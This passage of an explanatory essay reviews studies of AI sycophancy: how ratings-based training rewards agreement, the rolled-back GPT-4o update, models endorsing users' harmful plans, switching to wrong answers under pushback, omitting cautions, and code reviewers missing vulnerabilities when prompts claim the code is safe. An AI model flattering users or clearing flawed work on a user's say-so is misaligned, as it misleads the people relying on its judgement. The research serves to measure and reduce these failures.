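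The sample is small, with about 21 people for each combination of partner and tool if the groups were equal, and one of the researchers recruited them through professional contacts. The experiment also compared two descriptions of a tool and did not include a human specialist as an alternative. It therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that praise for a tool can strengthen the effect of a superior's wish for good news. Firms that promote their new AI system to staff while complaining about over-cautious audits have reason to take this seriously.

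### When the AI contradicts the client

Commerford and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which an automated system reports a problem. They gave 170 senior staff from Big Four firms, who averaged about four years' experience, the accounts of a fictional bank. The question was whether the bank had set aside enough money for loans that customers would not repay. Setting aside too little makes profit look higher, and evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

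The dispute was over the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm had examined three property price indices, and the bank had used only the two most favourable. Half of the auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and half that it came from its AI system. The figures and method were identical, and the firm approved both sources. The researchers also varied whether the bank had reached its own figure through the judgement of its loan officers and analysts or by applying market data uniformly. The auditors then proposed a correction to the accounts.

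| Average correction proposed, in $ million | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bank relied on its staff's judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Bank applied market data uniformly | 19.8 | 11.2 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors who had the AI's evidence proposed a correction more than 40% smaller than those who had the specialists' evidence. The systematic method was no less open to bias, since the bank had picked the indices. But auditors rated the quality of the bank's evidence more highly when the method was systematic, whether their own firm's evidence came from the AI or the specialists. Those with the AI's evidence proposed smaller corrections because of this better impression, while those with the specialists' evidence mostly did not.

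The auditors doubted the AI's expertise more than the specialists', and they thought managers would be harder to persuade with its evidence. Neither belief seems to explain the gap, which remained when the researchers controlled for either one.

The finding that the discount depends on the bank's method is fragile. It was statistically significant when the researchers left out 29 people who had wrongly answered a question about the source of the evidence or the bank's method, but not when all 199 were included. Only 4% of the auditors had ever worked with AI on an audit, so some of the discount may reflect unfamiliarity, and it may have shrunk as AI has become an ordinary part of the job.

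In a follow-up study, *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers evidence that a client had set aside $28 million too little for insurance claims. As before, the evidence came from either an AI or human specialists, but the accompanying memo was either a brief outline or a thorough account of the method and assumptions. With the brief memo, managers again proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI. With the thorough memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the human specialists than they had with the brief one, and the difference in corrections disappeared.

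This suggests that managers had been trusting the specialists because they were human. A detailed explanation led them to look more closely at the evidence instead, which made the AI's warning more persuasive and the specialists' less so. An audit firm can't assume that explaining a warning in more detail will always make its staff more likely to act on it.

Auditors' feelings about their own skills also affect how they treat advice from AI. Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports on two experiments with experienced auditors from firms in the Netherlands. Before working on a case that included good advice based partly on AI, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who had written about a weakness discounted the advice heavily, while those who had written about a strength discounted it less. The researchers think that auditors who feel behind on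 AI defend themselves by dismissing what it produces. Such auditors might dismiss a warning even if they had no wish to please the client, but by the same reasoning they should also dismiss an all-clear.

None of these experiments had the AI support the client's figure. They show that auditors can discount an AI's warning, but someone who distrusts AI in general would discount it too.

### Fraud tests that someone else built

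Auditors also fail to act on warnings for reasons that have little to do with whether the source is human. Many auditors build their own data analytic tests, which use software to look for anything unusual in a client's accounts, and pass them to a successor when they change jobs. Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby studied what happens after this handover, and AlphaGalileo summarised their work in *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*.

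They gave 173 audit practitioners the results of such a test. The client's sales were largely consistent with its other financial data and with industry trends, but one part did not fit, which raised the possibility of fraud. In one version of the scenario, the participant had developed the test; in another, a colleague had; and in a third, a colleague had developed it and left a detailed memo explaining how.

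Of those in the role of developer, 54% said that more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or to the client's management. Among those who had inherited the test, 26% did so, and with the memo 34%. (If the three groups were equal in size, the memo moved about five people.)

These auditors saw results that were reassuring apart from one red flag, as much real evidence is. Those who had inherited the test were more willing to settle for the reassuring part. They may have felt less responsible for the result, or may not have understood the test well enough to know what the red flag meant. The memo's effect suggests that a lack of understanding explains some of the difference.

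Nearly everyone who uses a commercial language model at work has inherited it, in the sense that somebody else built it and they know little about how. If the finding carries over to AI, these users will tend not to act on the model's warnings. But the experiment did not include a version in which the test came out clean, so we can't tell from it whether auditors would have trusted an all-clear from an inherited test more than one from a test of their own.

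### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Together, the auditor experiments suggest the hypothesis that people trust AI too much when it reassures them and too little when it warns them. A fair test needs to compare an AI that gives both false reassurances and false warnings with a human adviser who makes the same mistakes.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a test of this kind on school marks. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a colleague or an AI system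 and asked the teachers what mark they would give.

When the proposal was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made it and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the error averaged 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

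In this study, a harsh mark is the nearest equivalent to a warning, and a lenient one to an all-clear. If professionals accept an all-clear more readily, teachers should have deferred to the AI's lenient marks and overruled its harsh ones, but the result goes against this. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a marker look competent. Teachers who thought more highly of the AI's ability changed its harsh mark less. But they rated its ability after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

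The result for lenient marks is imprecise. The data are compatible with the AI label making the error anywhere from 0.6 points smaller to 0.4 points larger, a range that includes the 0.3-point effect found for harsh marks. But the difference between the harsh and lenient cases was statistically significant in an analysis of all the teachers together, so it is probably real.

Teachers also removed less of a three-point error when it was lenient than when it was harsh, whether a colleague or an AI had proposed the score. Lenient mistakes may be easier to let stand in general, and AI may not make this worse. But the lenient and harsh groups saw different student work, so this comparison is weaker than the one between a colleague and an AI.

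Marking also differs from an audit. Teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark in seconds, but nobody has such a list for a bank's property values. Teachers also gained nothing from a generous mark, because the reward, a €0.50 donation to charity, was for taking part. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general tendency to believe AI when it is lenient, but much weaker evidence about people who need a lenient answer.

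### Advice that matches what people already think

Research on selective adherence offers a different explanation. Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs and disregarding advice that does not. On this view, professionals have no fixed preference for all-clears or warnings. An analyst who suspects a break-in would readily accept an AI's warning, and one who thinks a nightly backup triggered the alert would readily accept its all-clear.

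*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment of this kind with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust, unlike the longer memos that Commerford and Holman gave to audit managers, possibly because the officers could compare the advice with their intuition, whereas the managers were looking at a technical estimate they could not easily make themselves.

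Selective adherence also occurs with advice from humans. In experiments on predictions about teachers' performance, people followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

Reassurance-seeking users will often believe what they hope is true. The buyers and sellers in the valuation experiments described earlier sincerely believed the figures that suited them. If such a user follows only advice that matches their beliefs, they will accept convenient all-clears and reject inconvenient warnings, as the hypothesis predicts. But the cause would be the user's stake in the outcome, and replacing the AI with a human advisor would change little.

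This version of the hypothesis fits most of the evidence, including the findings that auditors favoured the client when the partner wanted them to and that teachers with no stake in the outcome showed no particular preference for lenient AI. It doesn't explain why auditors discounted the AI's warning more than the specialists' warning, which looks like an additional effect of ordinary algorithm aversion.

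To test whether professionals over-trust a reassuring AI in particular, an experiment would need to give auditors or security staff a single file, have either an AI or a colleague clear or flag it, and vary whether participants gain from a clean result. It would also need to ask for their own view before showing the verdict, to separate what they believed from what they wanted. None of the experiments described here did all of this, so over-trust of this kind is still only a reasonable suspicion.

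### What analysts and regulators worry about

The security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected over-reliance to cause missed attacks. They also rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all of the interviews. It ranked above hallucination (when a model makes something up), which gets far more public attention. The researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, so the interviewees did not all think of it unprompted.

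Most of them blamed human factors. One manager described how a team gets used to a model that works well, skips a review because that is easier, and then skips it "again and again" until the model is making the decisions without anyone noticing. Others mentioned tiredness, heavy workloads and feeling less accountable for a decision shared with a machine. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. Some also pointed out that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although junior staff are supposed to benefit most from its help.

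The majority wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The damage a missed attack can cause supports this approach, but it works only if analysts act on the warnings. The auditor experiments show that professionals can discount a machine's warning even before they have tired of false alarms.

Audit regulators have complained that auditors rely too much on some sources and too little on others. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Commerford and colleagues cite a 2017 speech by Harris, then a PCAOB board member, for the concern that auditors might rely too heavily on advanced technology. They also cite PCAOB inspections that found auditors frequently fail to consider contradictory evidence from their own valuation specialists.

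These complaints are compatible if auditors tend to rely on whichever source agrees with the client. In that case, a general instruction to trust AI less could backfire, because it would give an auditor under pressure to accept a client's figure an official reason to ignore the one system that had flagged it.

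## Why would a language model lean towards telling users that things are fine?

The main reason is probably training. Developers train language models partly on how much people like their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The model therefore leans towards agreement, and says things are fine mainly when the user hopes they are. If auditors do rely on whichever source supports the client, a model that readily supports the client is a poor second opinion.

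A model may also yield to the user because it has low confidence in its answer, or leave out a caution because the user asked for a recommendation. Neither explanation involves pleasing the user. There is also good evidence that ordinary AI advice helps people on average, even though it tends to side with them.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

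Some of these signals come from people. Typically, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They can't rate every answer the model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

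Suppose the finance chief with the unsold coats asks about the $1 million estimate. One answer calls it reasonable, another raises doubts, and raters can't tell which is right. If they pick the agreeable answer 60 times out of 100, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The score then includes the raters' preference for agreement, even though nobody asked them to reward it.

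The last step can turn a mild preference into a strong habit, because the training pursues the higher score instead of copying the 60:40 split. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength written as β, for moving far from the starting model. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, that is a factor of about 58, so a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 98% of the time. (The figures are invented, and real training may not get that far.)

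Raters also reward accuracy when they can see it. If they notice that the estimate is wrong and 90 out of 100 choose the answer that raises doubts, that answer scores 2.2 points higher and training favours it instead. On this account, sycophancy should be worst where raters can't easily check the answer.

Sharma and colleagues made an early case for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in several leading models of the time, according to Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). They suggested that it came partly from the ratings, because people tended to prefer answers that matched their expectations over more accurate ones.

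### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It could presumably have confirmed a user's worst fears too.

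The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So training can also discourage sycophancy, depending on what the developer rewards. The effect of the ratings signal is hard to isolate because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

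The checks before release failed for a similar reason. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. User approval had helped to train the model, and OpenAI then treated it as evidence that the training had worked. A company that chooses a compliance assistant by asking staff how they liked the trial version risks the same mistake.

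### What "49% more often" measures

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gap was much wider than this figure suggests, which is 58 approvals by the models for every 39 by people.

The researchers used 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human answer. Among answers that took a clear side, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also treats the figures as percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

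A second set contained 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The third set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including one writer's idea of copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a side. The headline figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. The first of these compares the models with actual human advice, the second compares them with a fixed zero, and the third has no human comparison.

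An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gave the headline figure as 50% and included the counts behind the advice results. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of answers took no clear side, and the researchers left these out. When every answer is counted, GPT-4o explicitly approved in 19% of cases and people in 12%, while two other models approved about as often as people did. The difference was larger for explicitly withholding approval, which people did in 19% of answers and the models in 2% to 7%.

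For someone who wants an all-clear, this lack of objections may matter more than the praise. When the researchers tried neutral answers, people often took them as approval. A finance chief could do the same when a model discusses an estimate at length without criticising it.

The human answers were mostly top-rated comments from Reddit, where people may be blunter than a colleague. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the exact rates are for systems that developers have since replaced.

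### People who liked being told they were right

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 of them discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than the other group.

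Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to Stanford (2026), they rated the agreeable and the critical AI as equally objective. These results support the first step of the training account, because a developer who used such ratings would reward agreement.

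In another of the experiments, some participants were told that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from a person trusted the source more, but the agreeable advice influenced both groups about equally. A user's general distrust of AI may therefore offer little protection against an answer they like.

The study compared a chatbot that defended the user with one that condemned them. It shows that people prefer the one that defends them, but it does not show how an ordinary chatbot compares with no advice, or whether people would like more agreement than they already get.

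### Students who followed their own mistakes

Software problems, unlike most quarrels, often have a provably correct answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program with a chatbot's help. The study used two chatbots, only one of which had instructions to be sycophantic.

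The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the less sycophantic one.

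Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. They could display the program's performance figures as they worked, but this did not prevent the harm. Reading those figures takes some skill, though, and the researchers had deliberately not told the students which measure to improve.

The sample was small and the results varied widely between students. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. An ordinary assistant would not have this information, so the experiment probably overstates how much a user would gain from switching off sycophancy alone.

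In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code. They differed when people stated a mistaken belief, so the researchers had students start from their own hypotheses. Asking "what is wrong with this estimate?" instead of "is $1 million reasonable?" may therefore give a model less to agree with, but a user who wants reassurance has little reason to ask it that way.

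### Giving way because of uncertainty

A model that changes its answer after a user objects may look sycophantic when it was simply unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two using multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business. They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, using entropy:

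H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and one bit if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then had the model choose an answer, suggested a different one that was wrong, and recorded whether it switched.

| Average across seven models | Switched when answers had been consistent | Switched when answers had varied |
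|---|---|---|
| Business questions | 16% | 30% |
| Economics questions | 10% | 38% |

GPT-5.4, the one leading commercial model in the test, switched on 14% of the business questions it had answered consistently and 30% of those it had answered inconsistently. Uncertainty matters, but it does not explain most of the switching. The models switched 19% of the time on business questions overall, and excluding every question they had answered inconsistently only reduces this to 16%.

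When a model switches its answer to a question it had answered consistently, Guo and colleagues attribute the switch to sycophancy from training. But they did not test the same models before that training, so this part of their explanation is an assumption. Disagreement can also be a good reason for a model to reconsider an answer, even one it has given a hundred times.

Models switched more often when the user seemed to be an expert or the suggestion was plausible. A finance chief defending a valuation usually has both advantages. The model is also likely to be unsure about future sales. Better evidence, such as sales from previous clearance seasons, should reduce that uncertainty but would not remove a trained habit of agreeing.

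### Leaving out the caution

Okumura studied cases where the user did not push for any particular answer. He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a statistical link too weak to show cause and effect. Some prompts asked for an academic assessment of the evidence, while others asked for practical help, such as a recommendation or an explanation for management.

Okumura tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. They gave the appropriate caution in 92 to 100% of the academic cases but only 7 to 18% of the practical ones. Only one of 200 answers to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale included the caution. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their answer "from the perspective of causal relationships", they gave the caution in 71 to 100% of cases.

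As in the emergency-care study, the models evidently knew enough to give the warning. Okumura regards the omission as a subtle form of sycophancy, since someone who asks for a plan presumably expects one. But the models may have been answering the question as asked, in which case a user hoping for bad news would have missed the same warning. The follow-up request also hinted at the desired answer, so some of the models' improvement may itself be compliance.

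A model's lean towards reassurance could have serious effects for a business user. If a compliance officer asks for a paragraph telling the board that new training has reduced violations, the model may write a fluent one that doesn't mention that violations were already falling. Asking the model to assess the claim before it writes the paragraph would probably help.

### Advice that leans and still helps

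The most important evidence against a pessimistic view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, tax calculations, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

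The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Some of this was a side effect of how three yes-or-no decisions work, and a measure that allows for it gives 0.13. Most of the 249 experts whom the researchers surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen, as it should have if the chatbot simply reinforced people's views. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

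The likely reason is that a slanted answer can still contain useful facts and some opposing arguments. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Users may also expect some flattery and allow for it, which would fit the finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

Sycophancy still had a downside. With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the convergence almost disappeared. This makes the result easier to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues and Bo and colleagues. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, and an ordinary assistant can be better than no advisor but worse than a franker one.

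They also found little sign that users are pushing companies to make models more sycophantic. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every model gave more support than opposition on average, but this tendency had not grown since 2024. People seem to like some agreement, and current models may already provide about as much as they want.

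### From personal advice to professional work

Professional questions often have a right answer, which should make sycophancy easier to train away, but an all-clear is harder to score than most answers. A developer can run a program and reward the model if it works, whatever the user thought of it. But a program can pass every available test and still contain a security flaw, and a person rating an answer about an audit may not know whether a balance is fairly stated. Unless someone has planted the problem or already found it, the developer may have to reward whichever answer sounds better.

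In these experiments, models and users went wrong even when there was a right answer. Models switched to wrong answers on business questions that had correct ones, and students followed bad advice even though they had performance figures available. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence on both objective and subjective tasks, with no significant difference between them, so the benefits of AI advice do not seem to depend on there being a right answer either.

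A larger difference is what the user stands to gain. Participants in the objective tasks earned a bonus for being right, so they had a reason to notice the opposing arguments and discount the flattery, whereas the finance chief earns a bonus if the profit holds up. Buyers and sellers in the valuation experiments misjudged a company's value even when researchers paid them for accuracy, and people with a real stake in the answer may do worse. None of the experiments on sycophantic chatbots included users who would profit from being wrongly told that things were fine.

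A model's tendency to agree with users may also push its professional verdicts in either direction. Someone who describes a quarrel usually hopes for approval, but a model that agrees with a security analyst who suspects a break-in may support a false alarm. The training account predicts that a model's verdict will move with the user's stated belief, and that it will miss more problems when the user says all is well. The 49% figure doesn't measure how many real problems a model would then miss. Measuring that requires files with known flaws and a user who says the code is safe or a client who wants the accounts approved.

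## Does a model miss more flaws in code when told the code is safe?

Most tested models miss more flaws when the prompt says the code is safe. In one experiment, detection rates fell by 7 to 94 percentage points. The largest drops are weaker evidence about a model's skill than they seem, because those models were already flagging sound code as readily as flawed code.

Code suits this kind of test because the right answer is often on record. When developers repair a publicly reported vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use), the project's history keeps the versions of the file from just before and just after the repair. A reviewer who understands the flaw should flag the first version and clear the second. Researchers can keep the code the same and change only the text that accompanies it. Nobody could make that comparison for Medlab's security firm.

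### One file, five prompts

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 patched files, all from open-source projects. The typical file had about 700 lines and the typical patch changed five of them, so the vulnerable and patched versions look nearly alike. Each model judged every file under five prompts: one neutral, two suggesting weakly or strongly that the code had a flaw, and two suggesting weakly or strongly that it had none. The strongest reassurance stated outright that the file did not contain a particular type of vulnerability.

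| | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, strong reassurance | False-positive rate, neutral prompt | False-positive rate, strong reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
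| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to flagging 9. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant. The weaker suggestion that the code was secure lowered the rate by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than 2 for the other four models. With many models, then, a user who states as fact that the code is clean may do much more harm than one who only sounds hopeful.

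The alarming prompts changed little, since most of the models were already flagging nearly everything. (Claude 3.5 Haiku was erratic. A weak hint that the code might have a flaw made it flag fewer of the vulnerable files.)

Misleading remarks from users also affect more subjective judgements about code, such as whether it contains "code smells", which are signs of poor design. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), such remarks reversed up to 72% of models' decisions about unchanged code.

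### More all-clears, no worse than before

The false-positive columns affect how the recall columns should be interpreted. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini cleared 15 files, 7 of them wrongly. With the strong reassurance, it cleared 483, 238 of them wrongly. Nearly half were wrong both times, as would be expected from clearing files at random in a set that is half vulnerable. The reassurance made the model much less likely to flag a file, but the model could barely tell safe files from vulnerable ones even with the neutral prompt.

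For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the false-positive rate fell by 41 points and recall by 22, so the gap between the two rates widened. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that reassurance improved the model's judgement, because a model that flags almost everything will flag good and bad files at similar rates even if it can tell them apart.

Some teams would prefer the reassured model. At the costs used earlier, $500 for a false alarm and $49,500 for a miss, and with 100 problems among 10,000 items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $4.87 million at its neutral error rates. That is barely less than the $4.95 million cost of passing every item without review. At its reassured rates it would cost about $3.93 million. But the saving is an accident, because the reassuring sentence had nothing to do with the costs or the code. The same sentence led GPT-4o-mini to pass almost everything.

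Alexopoulos and colleagues also read the explanation for every flag on a vulnerable file. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 named the real flaw in 54% of these explanations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42%. Most of the others described a different problem. The figures rose to 62% and 59% under strong reassurance. Multiplying these rates by recall shows that Opus identified the real flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 55% under strong reassurance, and Sonnet in about 41% and 44%.

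So for these two models, the reassurance removed hardly any warnings that would have led a developer to the known flaw. But a developer who reads only the verdict is worse off, because with the reassurance Sonnet marks about a quarter of the vulnerable files as safe, up from 3%. GPT-4o-mini did much worse on both measures, and named the real flaw in only 8 files when the prompt included the reassurance.

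The table overstates the false-positive rates, because a patched file can contain other bugs. The researchers examined 240 flags on patched files and found that a quarter pointed to a real bug that the project later fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was more than half. Some of the flags that the reassurance suppressed were presumably correct too. The models may also have seen some of the later fixes in training, in which case they were recalling those bugs rather than finding them.

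Newer models still often flag both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave models 1,000 pairs of functions, the small units that make up a program. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in only 11%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 53% and 18%. They found that a common detection score, F1, mostly tracks how often a model flags both versions. Customers can learn very little from a vendor's high recall on vulnerable code unless the vendor also reports the matching false-positive rate.

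### Authors, instructions and earlier verdicts

Reviewers more often see who wrote the code, what an earlier scan concluded, or why the team is in a hurry than are told outright that a file contains no flaw of a given type. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested such cues on eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions and 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version.

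| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The team's principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 18% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked it safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 24% |
| Task wording | Recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach | 33% |

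The averages also include a second wording of each cue. They come from this formula, where R is recall:

effect = |R_alarming − R_reassuring| / R_neutral.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under a neutral prompt, 61% after an earlier verdict of "safe" and 89% after one of "vulnerable". The 28-point gap between the two verdicts is 38% of the neutral rate, but only 12 of those points come from the reassurance. The other 16 come from the "vulnerable" verdict, which raised recall above its neutral level. The 18 to 33% range is therefore not the share of flaws that a model misses because it was told the code is safe.

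Comparing the reassuring version with the neutral prompt comes closer to that. On the C and C++ functions, an earlier verdict of "safe" lowered recall for six of the eight models, and by about 9 points on average across all eight. The remark about delays lowered recall for every model, by 25 points on average, while its alarming counterpart barely changed recall.

That remark makes no claim about the code. The user mentions the consequences of a false alarm without giving figures, and leaves out the consequences of a miss. A model that adjusts to whichever consequences the user mentions can become as lenient as the user wants, even if no one says anything false.

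Across all the cues, each point that recall rose from the reassuring to the alarming version came with an average rise of 0.99 points in the false-positive rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob. The cues shifted the alarm threshold but left the ability to tell good code from bad about the same.

The cues are arguably evidence, since a junior developer probably writes more flaws than a security engineer and a competent scanner's verdict should count for something. Shahriar and colleagues argue that alarming cues didn't make models inspect code more closely, because the models also flagged more sound code. This doesn't show that it is irrational to give an earlier verdict some weight, and a human reviewer would probably do so too. But a team that adds a model as a second check gains little if the model's answer partly repeats the first one.

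Context affected the detection of subtle flaws more than obvious ones. The author cue changed recall by 17 points on average for flaws that a reviewer can find only by following the program's logic, such as a possible division by zero, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern.

Some models reacted the opposite way. GPT 5.2 flagged 94% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when told the security engineer had written them and 90% when told the junior developer had. It also flagged fewer after an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" (81%) than after "safe" (90%). Mistral Small 3 showed the same reversal when the prompt gave the earlier verdict explicitly, but not when it mentioned only that the code had passed or failed a routine check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 27 verdicts on the C and C++ functions when the stated author changed, but 12 moved one way and 15 the other, so the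 changes nearly cancelled out.

The researchers could not explain these reversals. The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so the reversals count towards the averages as if they were ordinary deference. The reversals also mean that an organisation can't rely on a simple correction, such as treating every all-clear given to a hopeful user as slightly too generous, and has to test the model it uses.

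Higher recall from a reversed reaction did not necessarily mean that the model had found the real flaw. When the prompt named the security engineer as the author, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had otherwise cleared, but it identified the real flaw in only two of them.

### False assurances and false alarms

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) instead studied claims that a model could check against the code itself. It used static analysis, in which software inspects a program without running it. Many review systems pass the findings of a static analysis tool to a language model. Liu and Gao built their own tool so they would know which of its findings were true.

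Suppose a function uses a number to pick an item from a list, and a negative number would make it read the wrong part of memory. The vulnerable version does nothing to prevent this. A false assurance is a note that the function checks the number first, citing a line that does something else. A false alarm is a note that the patched version lacks a check it actually contains. Anyone who reads the function can discover either error. Liu and Gao compared these false notes with true notes about the same operations.

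The study covered 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations, with 16,572 audits in total. The model that Liu and Gao call deepseek-chat flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. It cleared 67% of the patched functions when the notes were true and 79% when they raised a false alarm. False assurances significantly lowered recall for four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

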